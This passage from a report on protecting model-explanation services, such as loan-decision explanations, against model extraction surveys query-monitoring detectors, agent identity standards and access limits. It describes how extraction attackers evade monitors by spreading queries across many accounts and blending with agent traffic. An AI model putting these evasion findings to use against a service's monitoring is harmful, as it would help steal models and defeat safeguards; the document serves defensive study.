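| 100% | 100% | 77.8% |

In its original form, PRADA did no better than guessing on text. It flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers.

The new detector depends on large batches. In a test on five of the pairings, it caught 93.6% of batches containing 10% attack traffic when each batch held 1,500 requests, but only 4.8% when each held 100. It also depends on reference records of past traffic that are free of attack requests. When attack requests made up 5% of those records, the false-alarm rate rose to 62.7%.

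Results on real traffic were worse. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) applied the same kind of test to 24 weeks of real chatbot conversations. The target false alarm rate was 1%, but the actual rate was 11.6%. The test caught 60% of simulated campaigns that used mathematics problems, 32% that used programming tasks and 1% that used general instructions. Real users change topics from week to week, for instance when homework is due, and a batch test can flag that change as an attack.

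### One attacker with many accounts

Juuti and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker could avoid PRADA by dividing the queries among enough customers. *FlowGuard* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on an image classifier. When one customer sent all 200 attack queries, PRADA detected 83% to 84% of them. When 100 customers shared the same queries, it detected none, because each customer sent only about two, far too few for PRADA to analyse.

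FlowGuard blocks any query that looks unlike the model's normal inputs, regardless of which customer sent it, so an attacker can't evade it by using more accounts. It caught 96.5% of one attack's queries and all of another's, but it also blocked 17% of legitimate queries. A lender could hardly accept that rate, because the people turned away would tend to be honest applicants with unusual finances. Both attacks used artificial images, so the test doesn't show whether FlowGuard would detect an attacker who used realistic records. Schwarzer and colleagues also ran each test only once, on one dataset.

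Defenders can also look for accounts whose requests shift in the same direction. Khilar simulated campaigns of 50 accounts, each about as active as an ordinary user. Detectors that examined one account at a time caught at most 1% of them. On later data not used to design them, detectors that looked for coordinated groups caught the simplest campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms.

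But the attacker's accounts made up at least 14% of those being monitored. When their share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught the campaigns and kept false alarms low. On a service with 100,000 accounts, 50 attacker accounts would make up 0.05%.

None of these detectors was tested on callers who ask a classifier for explanations. A service that explains loan decisions would also receive far fewer requests than a popular chatbot, so detectors that need large batches of requests would be harder to use there.

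### What changes when agents are the callers

Fast, repetitive traffic was a reasonable sign of trouble on services meant for people, but it is a weaker sign when honest customers use AI agents. Suppose a loan-comparison agent submits 500 applications to a lender in one afternoon through one account, each for a different user. A limit of ten explanations per account would leave 490 people without an explanation. If the agent had invented the 500 applicants to study the lender's model, its traffic could look much the same.

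Khilar's results already show this problem with human customers. When simulated teams ran a standard set of test questions from three or ten accounts, one of the group detectors raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks, because it detects coordination and legitimate teams also coordinate.

Khilar also proves a limit for any detector that sees only the queries. Suppose that honest groups whose requests look exactly like the attacker's are present in a share π of weeks. The detector must then respond to both in the same way. If the company accepts false alarms in a share α of weeks, then

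share of attacks detected ≤ α ÷ π

If the false-alarm rate (α) is 1% and a similar honest group is active in 20% of weeks (π), the detector can catch at most 5% of attacks. If such a group is active every week, the limit falls to 1%, which is no better than the false-alarm rate. π is likely to rise as agents become common.

Agents that pass on real people's requests are the hardest case, since their traffic may look identical to those people's own. In the Moonshot case that Anthropic reported, the forwarded requests came through 5,380 accounts, or about six requests a day per account by Khilar's calculation. To tell such callers from honest ones, a company needs information beyond the queries, such as who runs the agent and whom it represents.

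### Public work on agent identity

The draft NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., February 2026) proposes a project to apply existing identity standards to AI agents. The project would cover how to identify an agent, how to link it to the user who delegated authority to it, and how to log its actions so that someone remains accountable.

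The paper lists several standards that could help. OAuth lets a person give software limited access to a service through a token, a digital pass that the software presents with each request. OpenID Connect builds on OAuth to confirm who someone is. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI models to outside tools and data, relies on both. With such a system, the lender could issue a token that lets an agent collect only the decision on one named person's application.

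However, the proposed project focuses on agents that companies use internally. It leaves external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work, and an agent approaching a lender on an applicant's behalf would be one of these. The paper doesn't mention explanations of automated decisions, but it raises the questions of how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources and whether the user is entitled to see the result. The same questions apply to an agent service that holds many users' explanations.

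The work is still at an early stage. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses and that in November the demonstration project was still only planned. NIST has also published blog posts on the subject, including Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026) in August and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) in October. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse, which matter because someone who stole an agent's token could request explanations in the name of the agent's user.

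The US government also has no unified way to establish an agent's identity across its agencies, according to Doug Cossa, an official cited in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

### Explaining only real decisions

The lender could explain only decisions it has already made about people whose identity it has checked. An agent would have to prove it had the applicant's permission. These rules would block attacks that depend on invented applicants or on submitting a counterfactual as a new query, and would still satisfy the legal duties to explain.

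Honest users could no longer explore their options before applying, and people without standard identity documents could lose access entirely. The lender could reduce the first problem with a public calculator that gives only rough answers, although even these reveal something about the model.

This proposal is untested. It wouldn't stop real applicants from pooling their explanations, so the lender would still need to limit how precise each explanation is.

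### Counting people instead of accounts

Someone with 100 accounts could get 1,000 explanations under a limit of ten per account, so the lender could apply the limit to each verified person or organisation instead. *ADAGE* (2025), a defence for graph neural networks, suggests having a trusted third party ensure that each user has only one identity.

If applicants used agents, the lender would need two counts. It would count and limit the explanations about each applicant, so that 500 users of the same service don't have to share one person's allowance. It would also count the explanations that the service's operator had collected, and decide whether a large total suggested that the operator was copying the lender's model or that the service was popular.

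Counting people across accounts reduces privacy because somebody has to keep a record of who asked which company for what. Identity checks also exclude some honest users and don't stop an attacker who recruits real people or uses forged documents.

Counting explanations per person is untested as a defence for explanation interfaces, but some evidence suggests that linking accounts helps. When Khilar assumed that a provider had already identified 30% of a campaign's accounts, the group method found 96% to 100% of all of them. The test also assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size, which made the task easier.

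*ADAGE* also considers giving each account a differently transformed version of the model's output, so that answers from several accounts are harder to combine. This can work for embeddings, which customers feed into their own software. It doesn't suit counterfactuals, because two people with the same finances should get the same income threshold.

### Fuller access for auditors

A company could give the public short explanations and reserve exact gradients, scores and counterfactuals for approved auditors. Anonymous callers would then not see the most revealing explanations, but auditors could still check the model for discrimination. Oksuz and colleagues note that the review by Allana and colleagues recommends access based on a person's role, query restrictions and monitoring.

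Applicants would have to trust the auditor to notice errors they could no longer see themselves. If the company chose its own auditors, it could exclude critical ones, and journalists or consumer groups might have too little information for an independent check. An auditor's account would be a valuable target for thieves, so it would need its own limits and logs.

Role-based access, which can give auditors fuller explanations than the public, is an established security practice, but Oksuz and colleagues list access control only as a proposed defence against attacks that use explanations. A useful test would measure how well a model resists copying through the public explanations and how many planted flaws auditors find with the fuller ones.

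### Protecting stored reports

Query limits don't protect existing reports, so Oksuz and colleagues recommend treating those reports as sensitive data. That means checking the identity of anyone who opens them, giving staff and software only the access they need, encrypting the files, deleting them after a set period and logging each access.

These are long-established security measures, but Oksuz and colleagues cite no experiment that measures how much they reduce reconstruction from explanations. The measures also can't recover a report once the applicant has posted it online or an agent has sent it to another service. A token could limit what an agent may collect from the lender, but the agent's operator would have to set rules for what the agent does with the report afterwards.

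Deleting explanations can also harm applicants. CK's dispute with Dun & Bradstreet lasted more than five years, and someone in a similar dispute might need the original explanation as evidence. The lender could give the applicant a copy and delete its own, but the applicant would then be responsible for keeping it safe. To avoid that, the lender could keep one sealed copy until the deadline for a legal challenge has passed, though someone could steal it before then.
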